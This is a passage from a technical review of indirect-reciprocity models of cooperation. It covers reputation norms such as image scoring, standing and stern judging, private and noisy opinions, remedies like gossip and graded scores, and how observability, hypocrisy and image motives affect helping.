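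The four principles settle five of the eight judgements that a third-order assessment rule has to make. The other three can each go either way, which gives 2³ = 8 rules. They concern a good donor who helps a bad recipient, a bad donor who helps a bad recipient, and a bad donor who refuses one. The assessment rule then determines the action rule. In two of the eight norms, bad donors help bad recipients because helping restores their reputation and refusing does not. In the other six, they refuse.

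The three judgements left open have little effect on stability because the situations they cover rarely arise. When errors are rare, few players are bad, so two bad players seldom meet, and good donors who follow the norm never help bad recipients. A player who becomes bad loses about one donation before the next chance to recover, so helping good recipients benefits the donor whenever b exceeds c.

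These results assume that opinions are shared. When observers can disagree about who is bad, they may also disagree about whether a refusal was justified, and some of the eight rules then do much worse.

*Indirect reciprocity beyond pairwise interactions* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2026) extends the search to public goods games, in which group members decide whether to contribute to a common pool. With three players, a donor may face two good partners, two bad ones or one of each, so an assessment rule makes 12 judgements. Five of these are again the same in all the most successful norms, and the other seven can vary, which gives 2⁷ = 128 norms. They share the principle "all good, help; one bad, halt", meaning that a donor contributes when both partners are good and does not if just one is bad.

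Contributing to a group that contains both a good and a bad player would also benefit the bad one, so refusing may be less harsh than it seems. Under twelve of the 128 norms, if too many people already have bad reputations, the population stays in a state where almost everyone is bad, because those people have too few chances to redeem themselves. This weakness does not occur with pairs.

Wei and colleagues also mention earlier work in which image scoring could sustain cooperation in three-player games if players helped only when all their partners had good scores. Berger and Grüne list several other exceptions to the rule that first-order information fails, including models with synchronised rounds of interaction, growing social networks, and three possible reputations instead of two. They consider these assumptions rather special, and their own defence of image scoring is more general.

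### Forgiving a few refusals

*Learning to cooperate via indirect reciprocity* (Berger, 2011) proposed another alternative, "tolerant scoring", a first-order rule that uses a longer memory than the two-score model and forgives single refusals. The paper showed that this rule can lead a society to stable cooperation.

Berger's model had only one discriminating strategy, which competed with unconditional cooperators and defectors. Berger and Grüne let more strategies compete. A donor sees a random sample of n of the recipient's past acts and helps if the sample contains no more than i refusals. The possible thresholds run from never helping to always helping. If a recipient has helped in a fraction p of past encounters and a fraction α of intended donations fail, the chance of receiving help with n = 3 and i = 1 is

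(1 − α) × (3p² − 2p³).

The bracketed term is the probability that at least two of the three sampled acts were acts of help. With α = 0.05, a population of these discriminators that starts with good records settles at p = 0.94, close to the maximum of 0.95. With n = 1, the chance of receiving help is (1 − α)p, which is less than p, so cooperation gradually disappears.

Their formulas also give the range of costs at which no other threshold can invade. For n = 3 and i = 1 with 5% errors, the cost must be between about 30% and 66% of the benefit. The running example of b = 3 and c = 1 is just inside this range, at 33%. For donors who see two acts and forgive one refusal, the range is only 10% to 19%, so stricter discriminators would invade in the running example.

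Stability is possible because an extra refusal hurts more when a player's record is already poor. In a sample of three acts, a first refusal loses a player no help, but a second loses all of it. Moderate discriminators do best because stricter players refuse so often that their samples frequently contain two refusals, while more forgiving players lose payoff by making extra donations that barely improve their chances of being helped.

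Tolerance thus solves the problem of errors, but it does not fully answer Leimar and Hammerstein's objection. In this model, players' payoffs depend on how often they help, not on whom they help. A player who ignored all records and helped 94% of recipients at random would have as good a record as the discriminators and earn as much. Selection would not remove such players, and if they became common, a good record would bring no reward. Berger and Grüne criticise the 2011 model for allowing too few competing strategies, since stability depends heavily on which ones are available. Their own result is open to the same criticism, because every strategy they allow is a threshold applied to the recipient's record.

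### When helping costs less with a cooperative partner

Clark and colleagues looked for cooperation in which every player strictly prefers following the strategy to deviating from it. They used a Prisoner's Dilemma in which both partners act at once. Each player gets 1 point if both cooperate and 0 if both refuse. A player who refuses a cooperating partner gets 1 + g points, and a player who cooperates with a refusing partner loses l points.

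With first-order records, cooperating has the same effect on a player's record whoever the partner is. A player can therefore strictly prefer to cooperate with good partners and refuse bad ones only if the player gives up less by cooperating when the partner also cooperates, so g must be smaller than l. Economists call this strategic complementarity. Mobbing a predator is an example, since it is always risky but much less so when others join in.

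The strategies in the model count each player's refusals. Partners cooperate if both counts are below a limit K, and otherwise both refuse. A player who reaches the limit has a bad record for life. If K is too low, accidental refusals eventually give almost everyone a bad record. If it is too high, players with clean records can cheat without risk. A player one refusal short of the limit must also not be tempted to cooperate with a bad partner just to protect their own record, which requires a large l.

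Together these requirements give the condition g < l/(1 + l). If g = 0.5 and l = 2.5, the right-hand side is 0.71, so the condition holds. With these values, up to 71% of players can have good records when lives are long and errors rare. Mutual cooperation occurs only when two of these players meet, which happens in about half of all encounters.

The donation game never meets this condition. A helper loses c whatever the partner does, so g and l are both equal to c/(b − c). With b = 3 and c = 1, both are 0.5, and l/(1 + l) is 0.33. More generally, Clark and colleagues find that records of a player's own acts rule out strict cooperation whenever g is at least as large as l. Their result supports using simple records in business partnerships or joint hunting, where one partner's effort makes the other's more worthwhile, but it does not support image scoring for the one-sided help that most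 image-scoring models describe.

Even in a suitable game, the records must be hard to falsify. *Robust Cooperation with First-Order Information* (Clark, Fudenberg and Wolitzky, 2019) shows that strict cooperation is also impossible if players can erase their records. In *Record-Keeping and Cooperation in Large Societies* (2020), the same economists find that far more behaviour becomes sustainable with slightly richer records, which can depend on what both partners did in an encounter. Such records let players distinguish someone who refused a cooperator from someone who refused another refuser, without tracing reputations back through earlier partners.

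### Community enforcement and second-order labels

Gaudeul, Keser and Müller (2019), in *The Evolution of Morals under Indirect Reciprocity*, credit the economists Kandori, Okuno-Fujiwara and Postlewaite, and Takahashi with showing that community enforcement can sustain cooperation among rational, forward-looking players even when they are randomly paired with new partners. They also describe a model by Heller and Mohlin in which seeing one randomly chosen act from a partner's entire history may be enough to sustain cooperation. The model assumes that memory of past interactions is accurate and goes back a long way, though it is spread among many people.

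These results are consistent with the evolutionary objection, because an ordinary equilibrium only requires that nobody can gain by deviating. Players who are indifferent between helping and refusing lose nothing by discriminating, and if all of them do, cooperation is an equilibrium. In an evolving population, however, indifference allows strategies to drift. Clark and colleagues therefore required strict preferences. They credit Takahashi, and also Heller and Mohlin, with noticing earlier that the comparison of g and l matters.

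Gaudeul and colleagues examined how much second-order information is needed for cooperation in a donation game with errors. In their model, each player carries a label with two entries: what the player last did, and what the recipient of that act had done before. The four possible labels allow 16 strategies, and nobody has to assign reputations. The label covers only two acts, whereas standing seems to require a longer chain of earlier encounters.

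Only two sets of cooperative equilibria were stable. When the cost of helping is low relative to the benefit, unconditional cooperators coexist with players who refuse only those who refused a helper. At higher costs, two more strategies can also be present. One refuses everybody whose last act was a refusal, as an image-scoring discriminator does. The other refuses only those who refused somebody who had also refused. So players who use first-order information can survive in a stable population, but only alongside others who check whether a refusal was justified.

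### Agents that learn from their own rewards

Geng and colleagues recently studied whether reinforcement-learning agents run into the same problem. They prove that a pattern of behaviour is stable under learning if each of its actions brings the agent a strictly higher expected return than the alternative, with later rewards discounted. By that standard, image scoring should fail for the reason Leimar and Hammerstein gave. An agent that values the future enough to help good recipients would also profit from helping bad ones, since both acts earn a good score.

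Their condition for image scoring, γq > c/b, avoids this problem only because their agents had to refuse bad recipients. It shows that agents can learn to help good recipients if everyone is certain to refuse bad ones, but not that agents would learn to refuse bad ones. Geng and colleagues find that the leading eight norms, under which observers approve of justified refusals, are all stable when γ > c/b and donors almost always know reputations. In simulations, agents that began by refusing everyone were able to reach each of the eight.

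Other results suggest that whether agents learn such norms depends heavily on the learning method. *The Reciprocity Gradient* cites a 2021 study by Anastassacos and colleagues in which learning agents could see one another's reputations but did not develop cooperation from scratch. To cooperate, they needed either some agents with fixed strategies or an additional reward built into the learning process.

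*The Reciprocity Gradient* considers an easier task, in which a single learner must work out how to behave in an established population that follows simple standing or stern judging. Several standard learning methods ended up treating everyone alike. The paper attributes this to how indirectly an act affects the agent's own rewards, through third parties' opinions and later decisions. A method that models the other agents and traces these effects through them learned to discriminate and earned 99% of the reward from full cooperation.

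The population never changed in these tests, so the tests show whether a newcomer can learn a norm but not whether the norm would survive. What counts as success also depends on the norm. Treating everyone alike is a mistake among players who use standing or stern judging, but among image-scoring discriminators who know enough of one another's scores, a learner would benefit most by helping everyone.

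## Models in which observers miss actions or disagree

Most of the results so far assume that everyone knows the recipient's reputation and agrees about it. In practice, some people miss an act, others misread it, and each keeps a private opinion. In most models that include these problems, disagreement harms cooperation more than missing information does.

### Gaps in what people know

If nobody sees an act, the donor's reputation stays the same. *Incomplete Reputation Information and Punishment in Indirect Reciprocity* treats this as a missed update, so reputations change less often. *Local stability of cooperation in a continuous model of indirect reciprocity*, which puts reputations on a continuous scale, reaches a similar conclusion for private opinions. Missed observations mainly affect how the population approaches its long-run state, not the state itself.

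Recipients whose reputation is unknown are harder to handle, because the donor must still decide whether to help and observers must judge that decision. Nakamura and Masuda searched for rules that handle this well. With three kinds of recipient (good, bad and unknown), there are 2³ = 8 action rules and 2⁶ = 64 assessment rules, or 512 combinations. Cooperation lasted only when donors helped good and unknown recipients and refused to help bad ones.

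When donor and observer always lack the same information, observers have to be suspicious, which means approving of help to a stranger and condemning refusal. If they excused both, a donor who helped a stranger would lose c and gain nothing.

The result changes if the donor and observer learn reputations independently. If each knows half of all reputations, then in half of all encounters only one of them knows the recipient's. Seven assessment rules then support cooperation, and three of them excuse any act towards a stranger. This leniency is possible because a donor who does not recognise the recipient may be watched by an observer who does, and who will condemn a refusal to help someone good. Nakamura and Masuda found that these lenient rules were relatively efficient and that three of the four suspicious rules worked even when people knew fairly few reputations.

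People in this model may lack an opinion, but two people who both have one never contradict each other.

### How one mistake becomes a disagreement

Suppose everybody watches every act and each observer independently misjudges 5% of acts. Under image scoring, two observers disagree about a donor only when exactly one of them errs, which happens with probability 2 × 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.095. Their opinions of the recipient don't affect how they judge the donor, so disagreement stays at 9.5% however long the game lasts.

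Under stern judging, the right act always depends on the recipient's reputation, so two observers who disagree about Ben reach opposite verdicts on Anna whether she helps him or refuses him, unless exactly one of them errs. If d is the share of people about whom two observers disagree, and e = 0.095 is the chance that exactly one of them errs, then after everyone has been a donor once more the share is

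d' = (1 − d)e + d(1 − e).

The first term covers new disagreements and the second covers inherited ones. Setting d' equal to d gives d = 1/2 for any error rate above zero. The next table starts from complete agreement.

| Times each person has been judged | Disagreement under image scoring | Disagreement under stern judging |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.5% | 9.5% |
| 2 | 9.5% | 17.2% |
| 3 | 9.5% | 23.4% |
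| 5 | 9.5% | 32.6% |
| 10 | 9.5% | 43.9% |
| 20 | 9.5% | 49.3% |

When two observers agree only 50% of the time, we can't predict one's opinion from the other's. Uchida and Sasaki (2013) studied this problem in *Effect of assessment error and private information on stern-judging in indirect reciprocity*. Defectors benefit from it because, whenever they refuse to help someone, half of the observers think the recipient deserved it. With b = 3 and c = 1, players who use stern judging help one another half the time and earn an average of 1 point per round, if each round includes one turn as donor and one as recipient. A defector also receives help half the time but never gives any, and so earns 1.5.

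Observers who disagree can also form two camps, with everyone thinking well of their own camp and badly of the other. Under stern judging, someone who helps a member of their own camp then looks good to that camp but bad to the other, because they helped a person the other camp considers bad. These judgments sustain the split. Oishi, Shimada and Ito (2012) proved in *Group Formation through Indirect Reciprocity* that certain norms lead a population to divide into two groups.

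Image scoring avoids all of this, but its average share of good opinions still falls to one half, as it does with shared opinions.

Simple standing does much better. Observers approve of helping anyone and of refusing to help a bad recipient, so two people who disagree about Ben can still agree that Anna did well to help him. Their disagreement about Ben leads them to disagree about Anna only if she refuses, and refusals are rare while most people are good. *Evolutionary stability of cooperation in indirect reciprocity under noisy and private assessment*, by Fujimoto and Ohtsuki (2023), gives equations for the long-run distribution of opinions. With 5% errors in judgement and no failed donations, the equations give about 11% disagreement and 90% cooperation.

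### The leading eight without a shared record

*Indirect reciprocity with private, noisy, and incomplete information* (Hilbe, Schmid and colleagues, 2018) examined how the leading eight norms perform when opinions are private. Schmid's thesis, *Evolution of cooperation via (in)direct reciprocity under imperfect information* (2021), gives the details. In the main simulations, there are 50 players, and a player who helps loses 1 point while the recipient gains 5. Each player sees 90% of acts, and observers mistake help for refusal, or the reverse, 5% of the time. Players using one of the eight norms compete with unconditional cooperators and defectors, and everyone tends to imitate those who earn more.

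Defectors predominated against four of the norms, including simple standing and stern judging. Players using a fifth norm survived alongside defectors, but came to regard everyone as bad and helped nobody. Two other norms persisted at moderate frequencies. Only "consistent standing" took over the population. Under this norm, good donors must refuse bad recipients, while bad donors redeem themselves by helping anyone. Even with these last three norms, cooperation typically stayed below 70% when Hilbe and colleagues varied the benefit, the error rate and the share of acts observed.

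They also traced the effects of a single disagreement. Everyone starts with a good opinion of everyone else, except that one player thinks badly of one other, and nobody makes any further mistakes. Under four of the norms, including simple standing, a large population usually recovers without a single refusal. Under stern judging, the disagreement causes one further refusal on average.

Fujimoto and Ohtsuki reached a more favourable conclusion about simple standing. They compared all 16 second-order assessment rules mathematically and found that simple standing can resist invasion by each of the other 15, while stern judging never can, however small the error rate. In a second paper, *Evolutionary stability of cooperation by the leading eight norms in indirect reciprocity* (2023), they extended the method to all eight norms but tested them only against unconditional cooperators and defectors.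 The outcome depends largely on how observers judge help given to a bad recipient.

| Observers' view of helping a bad recipient | Norms | Cooperation when judgement errors are rare | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good donors stay good | Simple standing and three others | Nearly complete | Unconditional cooperators invade when b/c is high |
| Good donors become bad, bad donors become good | Consistent standing and one other | About 80% | Less cooperation |
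| Every donor becomes bad | Stern judging and one other | At most 50% | Defectors invade |

Approving of help to a bad recipient stops disagreement from spreading, but unconditional cooperators then always keep their good reputation. Condemning such help exposes them but increases disagreement among everyone else.

The two papers reach different results for simple standing because they model unconditional cooperators differently. In the earlier paper, simple standing is stable when b/c = 3 and 10% of judgements are wrong. In the later one, with few errors, it is stable only when b/c is between 1 and 2. Unconditional cooperators in the earlier paper intend to think well of everyone but make mistakes like other observers, so they occasionally refuse to help someone, which harms their reputation. In the later paper, they help regardless of any opinion.

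With b = 3, c = 1 and 5% errors, players who use simple standing earn about 1.80 points per round. A newcomer who tries to approve of everyone but sometimes errs earns about 1.78 and cannot invade, but one who helps without judging anybody earns 1.85 and can invade. Simple standing can therefore survive when opinions are private, but in the running example only if generous players make the same errors as everyone else.

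The conflict with Hilbe and colleagues also comes from a difference in method. Fujimoto and Ohtsuki point out that they tested whether a common rule resists a rare alternative in a deterministic model, while Hilbe and colleagues measured how often chance and selection together spread one strategy through a finite population. A rule that resists rare alternatives in the first model can still be rare in the second. *The evolution of moral rules in a model of indirect reciprocity*, which covers rules up to third order, also found stable cooperation with private opinions, provided that interactions last long enough, because some rules take time to suppress disagreement.

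### Forgiveness and finer scores

Generosity stabilises cooperation in repeated games between the same two players, where forgiving an occasional refusal stops a mistake from starting a cycle of retaliation. *The evolution of indirect reciprocity under action and assessment generosity* tests whether generosity also helps the leading eight norms sustain cooperation. Generous observers sometimes assign a donor a good reputation when their norm prescribes a bad one, and generous donors sometimes help a recipient when it prescribes refusal.

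In one simulation, a third of the players used one of the leading eight norms, a third always helped and a third never did. The next table shows the opinions of the players who used the norm when each form of generosity occurred 5% of the time.

| Condition | Fellow users of the norm judged bad | Defectors judged good |
|---|---|---|
| No errors, no generosity | 0% | 0% |
| No errors, generous judgements | 4.1% | 7.2% |
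| 5% errors, no generosity | 11.6% | 7.5% |
| 5% errors, generous judgements | 12.5% | 13.9% |
| 5% errors, generous donors | 10.9% | 7.4% |

Generous judgements made players think worse of one another. When one observer forgives a player and others do not, they disagree about him, just as they would if that observer had misread his behaviour. Observers then condemn donors who still refuse to help him or, under some norms, donors who do help him. Generous donors slightly improved players' opinions of one another but did not bring about full cooperation in noisy conditions.

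Graded scores work better than simple good-or-bad opinions when observers make mistakes. In *Quantitative assessment can stabilize indirect reciprocity under imperfect information*, Schmid, Ekbatani and colleagues (2023) kept the leading eight but let each observer give everyone else a whole-number score, within a range such as −5 to +5. An act that is good under the norm adds one, a bad act subtracts one, and a score of 0 or more counts as good. As in the 1998 simulation, a single bad mark therefore matters little to a player with a high score. With only two possible opinions, one misread act would turn Anna from good to bad, and the observer's refusal to help her could then look unjustified to everyone else.

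With graded scores, four of the eight norms sustained cooperation well above 75% even when observers misread 10% of acts. Populations also recovered faster from a single disagreement. In a population of N players, recovery time grew only in proportion to N under all eight norms, whereas with two-valued opinions it can grow like N log N for some norms.

With graded scores, observers also take longer to detect people who stop cooperating. A player with +5 can refuse five good recipients in a row and still count as good. The model also assumes that everyone uses the same scale and threshold. If one person helps anyone at 0 or above and another requires +2, they will treat a recipient at +1 differently even though they have seen the same acts.

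### Bringing opinions together

The other remedies, of which gossip is the most familiar, are meant to make observers agree. *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation* (2025) models gossip on a continuous scale, from none, where opinions are fully private, to unlimited, where all observers share one opinion.

Gossip can make people agree without making them more accurate, however. Suppose 95% of people correctly think well of Anna, 5% wrongly think badly of her, and they copy one another's opinions at random until all agree. There is a 5% chance that they will all end up thinking badly of her, so the average error is unchanged. Nakamura and Masuda add that outside small populations, gossip may be inaccurate and may not reach everyone. It also takes effort, and in Suzuki and Kimura's model that effort was enough to prevent cooperation.

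A public institution can create agreement immediately by announcing one verdict on each donor. With a 5% error rate, stern judging then leaves 95% of players in good standing, whereas an average of 50% of opinions are good when people judge privately. But everyone shares each mistake, and a dishonest or captured institution could ruin anyone's reputation with the whole population. The models usually leave out these risks and the cost of running the institution.

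People may also ignore it. Suppose observers still judge donors themselves under stern judging, but each consults a bulletin about the recipient with probability a and otherwise relies on their own opinion. The bulletin publishes a single observer's opinions. Two observers are certain to agree about the recipient only if both consult it, so long-run disagreement is

d = e / [1 − (1 − 2e)(1 − a²)].

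Even a partly trusted institution reduces disagreement. With e = 0.095, disagreement falls from 50% if nobody consults the bulletin to 24% if each observer consults it half the time, and to 11% if they do so 90% of the time.

The same arithmetic applies when observers take the donor's perspective and ask whether Anna acted well given what she thought of Ben. If everyone always does this, a discriminator who refuses to help Ben because she thinks badly of him keeps her good name unless an observer errs, and disagreement stays at 9.5% even under stern judging. Fujimoto and Ohtsuki list such empathy among the mechanisms that helped in earlier models. It requires observers to know what Anna thought, but they can rarely check this, so a defector could claim to have thought badly of every recipient.

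An observer can also combine several observations before judging, an approach that Michel-Mata and colleagues studied in 2024. Suppose Anna always behaves well and observers misread 5% of her acts. If observers look at two acts instead of one, and condemn her only when both seem bad, the chance that an observer wrongly condemns her falls from 5% to 0.25%, and the chance that two observers disagree about her falls from 9.5% to 0.5%. However, observers need twice as many observations and excuse more bad behaviour. They judge someone who behaves badly half the time to be good in 75% of cases instead of 50%, and someone who always behaves badly to be good in nearly 10% instead of 5%. Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Reciprocity with Environmental Feedback*, report that a suitable degree of tolerance can remove disagreement and stabilise cooperation without public monitoring.

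Much of the newest theory still assumes that opinions are shared. In *Cooperation thrives when moral judgment matches moral conduct*, Peña, Garcia and Handfield (2026) evaluated 1,048,576 combinations of action rule and assessment rule across three classes of two-player game, assuming that everyone adopts one observer's verdict. In the combinations that were both highly cooperative and highly stable, observers gave a good reputation to exactly those who acted as the action rule prescribes. Of the leading eight, only stern judging and consistent standing meet this condition.

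Stern judging therefore goes from one of the best rules to one of the worst when people judge for themselves instead of accepting a shared verdict. Consistent standing holds up much better. Of the eight norms, it was the only one that Peña and colleagues found stable across all their games, and the only one that took over in the noisy simulations by Hilbe and colleagues.

Jiang and colleagues likewise have one observer in each group broadcast a verdict to the other members. In their model, behaviour also affects a common resource, which changes the payoffs. Lenient rules worked in poor environments that stayed fixed, but only strict rules lasted when behaviour changed the environment. Their case for strict rules depends on agreement within the group, so it does not apply to people who judge privately.

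### Personal experience and other people's opinions

In *Cooperation and social organization depend on weighing private and public reputations*, Cavaliere, Yang and colleagues (2024) simulated 100 agents in a model without assessment rules. The agents decide whether to trust a partner by combining any past experience with that partner and the opinions of others. Each agent's relationship with a partner improves when the partner cooperates and worsens when the partner does not, and agents weigh one another's opinions according to these relationships.

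Some agents listen only to friends, the agents they have a good relationship with. Others, which Cavaliere and colleagues call Heider agents, also draw conclusions from their enemies' opinions and treat an enemy's enemy as a friend. When an agent's own experience conflicts with other agents' opinions, two probabilities determine whether it cooperates.

Agents who listened only to friends built large-scale cooperation when they had an 80% chance of cooperating if their own experience and other people's opinions conflicted, whichever of the two was favourable. When they gave priority to one source, they failed to recognise many other cooperators. Heider agents cooperated more in those cases, but they split into two hostile camps when they gave other people's opinions priority or equal weight. Defectors also exploited them, since a defector makes enemies everywhere and so looks like a friend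 to many. Agents who listened only to friends outcompeted defectors under all three weightings, while Heider agents did so only when they put their own experience first.

Schmid's thesis includes simulations in which the use of third-party information evolves. When players met only a few times and information was poor, no cooperation emerged. With a moderate number of meetings and reliable information, players came to rely on reputations. With many meetings and noisy information, they relied on their own experience. When players saw only 1% of the interactions between others, selection no longer favoured indirect reciprocity under any conditions.

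### When simple scoring does well

When opinions are private, complex rules lose part of their advantage over image scoring, because image scoring ignores the recipient's reputation when judging a donor and so doesn't spread disagreements about the recipient. In Fujimoto and Ohtsuki's comparison of 16 rules, players who use image scoring invade simple standing when the benefit of help barely exceeds its cost (b/c around 1.1, with 10% errors). They give away less because they refuse to help people who have made justified refusals. They also lose some reputation, but this matters little when the benefit is so low.

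Schmid reports a similar result for consistent standing. When b is between 1.5 and 5 and c is 1, players who condemn even justified refusals, as image scorers do, can invade it. Both results show that the rules meant to replace image scoring are vulnerable to simpler judgements, but they do not show that ordinary image scoring is stable.

A version called Generous Scoring comes closer to restoring the original idea. Donors always help people they last saw helping, and sometimes help people they last saw refusing. Generous Scoring is part of the theory developed in *A unified framework of direct and indirect reciprocity* (Schmid, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2021), and it corresponds to the generous strategies that work in repeated two-player games.

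A simplified calculation shows why generosity helps here. Suppose b = 3, c = 1, observers misread 5% of acts, and each act affects one later encounter. Helping raises the chance that the next donor thinks well of a player from 5% to 95%. If donors refuse people with a bad score only with probability r, helping returns 3 × 0.9 × r points on average. This equals the cost of 1 point when r is about 0.37, so donors should help 63% of the people they think badly of. Cooperation then settles at about 97%, compared with 90% under simple standing with the same error rate.

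At this level of generosity, defectors and unconditional cooperators earn exactly what everyone else does, so neither has an advantage. Because payoffs are equal, selection does not keep generosity at this level. The level that equalizes payoffs also depends on b and c. If the benefit fell from 3 to 2 and donors stayed as generous, a donor would give up 1 point by helping and get back only 0.67, so defectors would spread.

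## Models of actors who know whether they are being watched

People can often tell whether they are being watched, and some may help only when they are. Donors in the models discussed so far could not base their decisions on whether they were being watched.

Suppose that others learn of an act with probability s, and that having a good reputation instead of a bad one is worth V points to the donor later. A self-interested donor should help when

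sV > c.

Suppose c = 1 and a good reputation brings one later donation worth 3 points. If others have a 90% chance of learning of the act, helping returns 2.7 points on average and is worthwhile. If the chance is 10%, helping returns 0.3 points on average and the donor does better by refusing.

However, V depends on how often people see one another's acts. *Incomplete Reputation Information and Punishment in Indirect Reciprocity* shows that if every act is equally likely to be seen, that likelihood does not affect whether cooperation is stable. When observers see one act in ten, a reputation lasts ten turns on average, so a good one is worth 30 points instead of 3. A 10% chance of gaining 30 points is worth the same as a certain gain of 3. This assumes that people live long enough to benefit, since someone with two turns left cannot collect ten donations. For people with long lives, a low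 chance of being seen discourages help only if other acts are more visible.

### Honest and hypocritical donors

Ohtsuki, Iwasa and Nowak (2015), in *Reputation Effects in Public and Private Interactions*, modelled a population in which a fraction p of encounters are public and the rest are private. A donor's act in public always affects their reputation, while others learn of a private act only with probability q. (In the 1998 models, q was the chance that a donor knew the recipient's score.) Donors know which setting they are in, but not whether a particular private act will become known. "Private" refers only to the setting, not to opinions, which everyone shares.

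An action rule now covers four situations, a good or bad recipient in public or in private, so there are 16 possible rules. Honest donors help good recipients and refuse bad ones in both settings. Hypocritical donors do the same in public but help nobody in private. Observers can also judge the same action differently in public and in private, for example by rewarding only private generosity, so there are 256 possible assessment rules.

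Suppose everyone is honest, and Anna, who has a good reputation, meets a good recipient in private. Helping costs her c. If she refuses, there is a probability q that others find out and she gets a bad reputation. She then keeps it until somebody sees her help again. The average chance that others learn of an act is

m = p + (1 − p)q,

so she waits 1/m turns on average, and loses a donation worth b in each. Honest behaviour can therefore be stable if

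qb/m > c.

Among hypocrites, a good reputation brings help only in public encounters, so it is worth pb per turn instead of b. Helping in public is then worthwhile if pb/m > c, which is the condition for hypocrisy to be stable under a suitable assessment rule.

The next table applies the first condition with b = 3, c = 1 and a 10% chance that a private act becomes known.

| Share of encounters in public | Average turns a bad reputation lasts | Expected cost of refusing a good recipient in private | Is private help worthwhile? |
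|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5.3 | 1.58 | Yes |
| 50% | 1.8 | 0.55 | No |
| 90% | 1.1 | 0.33 | No |

Private refusals are riskiest where most encounters are private, because a donor with a bad reputation then has few chances to repair it. Honest behaviour is stable only if q exceeds about 5% in the first row, 20% in the second and 31% in the third. Ohtsuki and colleagues predict that people stop helping in private when private encounters are rare and private acts seldom become known.

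Honest and hypocritical behaviour can sometimes both be stable. If half of encounters are public and q is 25%, an actor who refuses a good recipient in private loses 1.2 points on average in an honest population but only 0.6 among hypocrites, where a good reputation is worth less. Under simple standing, a population keeps whichever behaviour it starts with. Two communities with identical payoffs and visibility could therefore have very different observability effects.

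Universal defection is also always stable, and when benefits are low it may be the only stable outcome. For example, when p and q are both 20%, honesty and hypocrisy are each stable only if the benefit is more than 1.8 times the cost, so with b = 1.5 and c = 1 neither is stable.

Hypocrisy is stable under 48 of the 256 assessment rules, and honesty under only nine. Those nine use one of simple standing, stern judging or shunning in each setting. None of the nine uses image scoring, because it gives donors as much reason to help bad recipients as good ones.

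Ohtsuki and colleagues point out that these "honest" donors help in private because it benefits them on average, so the label is not moral praise. Someone who helps in private may therefore still care about reputation.

### When donors cannot be sure they are alone

Donors in this model know q, whereas real people have to guess it. *Why humans might help strangers* (2015) argues that people can never be certain that nobody is watching, and that the two possible mistakes are not equally harmful. People who wrongly assume that others are watching waste the effort or resources they put into helping, while those who wrongly assume that nobody is watching may lose a good reputation. If the second mistake is much more harmful, selection could favour a psychology that makes people behave as if others can usually see them.

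If a bad reputation would lose a player 30 points, refusing a 1-point donation is worthwhile only when the chance of being seen is below one in thirty. Few people could judge such a small chance reliably. This account can explain why people help even in a truly anonymous experiment, where they gain nothing, since they may be following a habit that served them well elsewhere. But it is hard to test unless researchers specify in advance how much evidence of privacy should change people's behaviour.

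### Helping in order to appear generous

The economists Bénabou and Tirole (2006), in *Incentives and Prosocial Behavior*, start from people's motives and ask what others infer from their acts. People differ in how much they care about the cause and about money, and observers cannot see either directly. In a simple version with no payment, a person helps when

v + xgD > c.

Here v is the person's own motive to help and g is how much they care about appearing generous. D is how much more generous observers believe helpers to be than non-helpers. Visibility, x, multiplies the value of appearing generous. It covers the chance that others learn of the act, the number who hear about it and how long they remember it.

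Suppose v is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across the population, c = 0.8 and g = 1. Helpers are then always 0.5 more generous on average than non-helpers, so D = 0.5. If nobody can see the decision (x = 0), 20% of people help, those whose own motive exceeds 0.8. The share who help rises to 30% at x = 0.2 and 70% at x = 1.

Some people therefore help even when unobserved, and being observed leads others with weaker motives of their own to help too. The benefit of a good image may be material or just the pleasure of being well thought of, so in this model being observed can increase helping even if nobody later rewards helpers. The model assumes that people desire esteem and does not explain how that desire evolved.

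D can also depend on how many people help. If most people are fairly generous and only a few are not, refusing carries more stigma as help becomes more common, because those who still refuse are increasingly the least generous. In one distribution Bénabou and Tirole consider, D is about 0.67 when almost everyone helps and 0.33 when almost nobody does. If people care enough about their image, the same community can settle on either widespread help or very little. The stigma is weaker if good deeds sometimes go unnoticed, because an apparent refuser may have helped.

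Payment makes helping less informative because observers can no longer tell whether a helper wanted to do good or wanted the money. Suppose these two motives vary independently and to the same extent across people, and y is the payment per unit of help. Observers then give an act a weight of 1/(1 + y²) as evidence of generosity. This weight is 1 without payment, one half at y = 1 and one fifth at y = 2. Payment attracts people who want money but discourages those who were helping partly to appear generous, so total help may fall.

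Bénabou and Tirole apply this to an experiment by Mellström and Johannesson, who invited 238 people to join a blood-donor programme. Among women, 52% agreed without payment, 30% agreed when offered about $7, and 53% agreed when they could give the money to charity. For men, the figures were 28%, 37% and 33%, and the increase with payment was not statistically significant. Bénabou and Tirole suggest that women have more reason to want to appear caring. This fits the results, but it is an assumption, and payment could also have weakened some women's own motive to donate. A more direct test would vary both payment and visibility. In the basic model, payment reduces the image benefit only when others can see the act, so it should discourage visible help more than hidden help.

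Publicity can also weaken generosity as a signal if some people care more than others about their image, because observers start to suspect that highly visible generosity is for show. At high levels of visibility, the total help motivated by image grows only with the cube root of visibility, so visibility must increase eightfold to double that help.

People may also act to preserve a good opinion of themselves. Bénabou and Tirole show that the same mathematics applies if people later forget their exact motives and judge their own character from what they did. An observability effect would then measure only concern for others' opinions, and people could help unseen partly to protect their self-image.

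### Why it may pay not to check

The models so far give people no reason to avoid finding out whether anyone is watching. In *Cooperate without looking*, Hoffman, Yoeli and Nowak (2015) proposed that people have one, because others may trust a person more for not checking what they could gain by behaving badly.

In the "envelope game", one player decides each round whether to cooperate, and a partner then decides whether to continue. An envelope contains the first player's payoff from defecting in that round, which is usually low but occasionally high. The first player may look inside before deciding, and the partner can see whether they do.

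Suppose the player earns 1 point for each round of cooperation, and each round has an 80% chance of being followed by another as long as the partner continues. Lasting cooperation is then worth 5 points. Defecting brings 2 points in 80% of rounds and 12 in the other 20%. A player who looks and finds 12 points will defect, since 12 is more than 5. But if the partner ends the relationship whenever the player looks, a player who looks does best to defect at once, which earns 4 points on average. The player therefore does better to cooperate without looking, which is worth 5.

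The partner has reason to insist on this if occasional defections do enough harm. Gaining 1 point in each of four rounds does not make up for losing 5 points in the fifth. Cooperation without looking can be stable when the value of the relationship lies between the average temptation and the greatest one.

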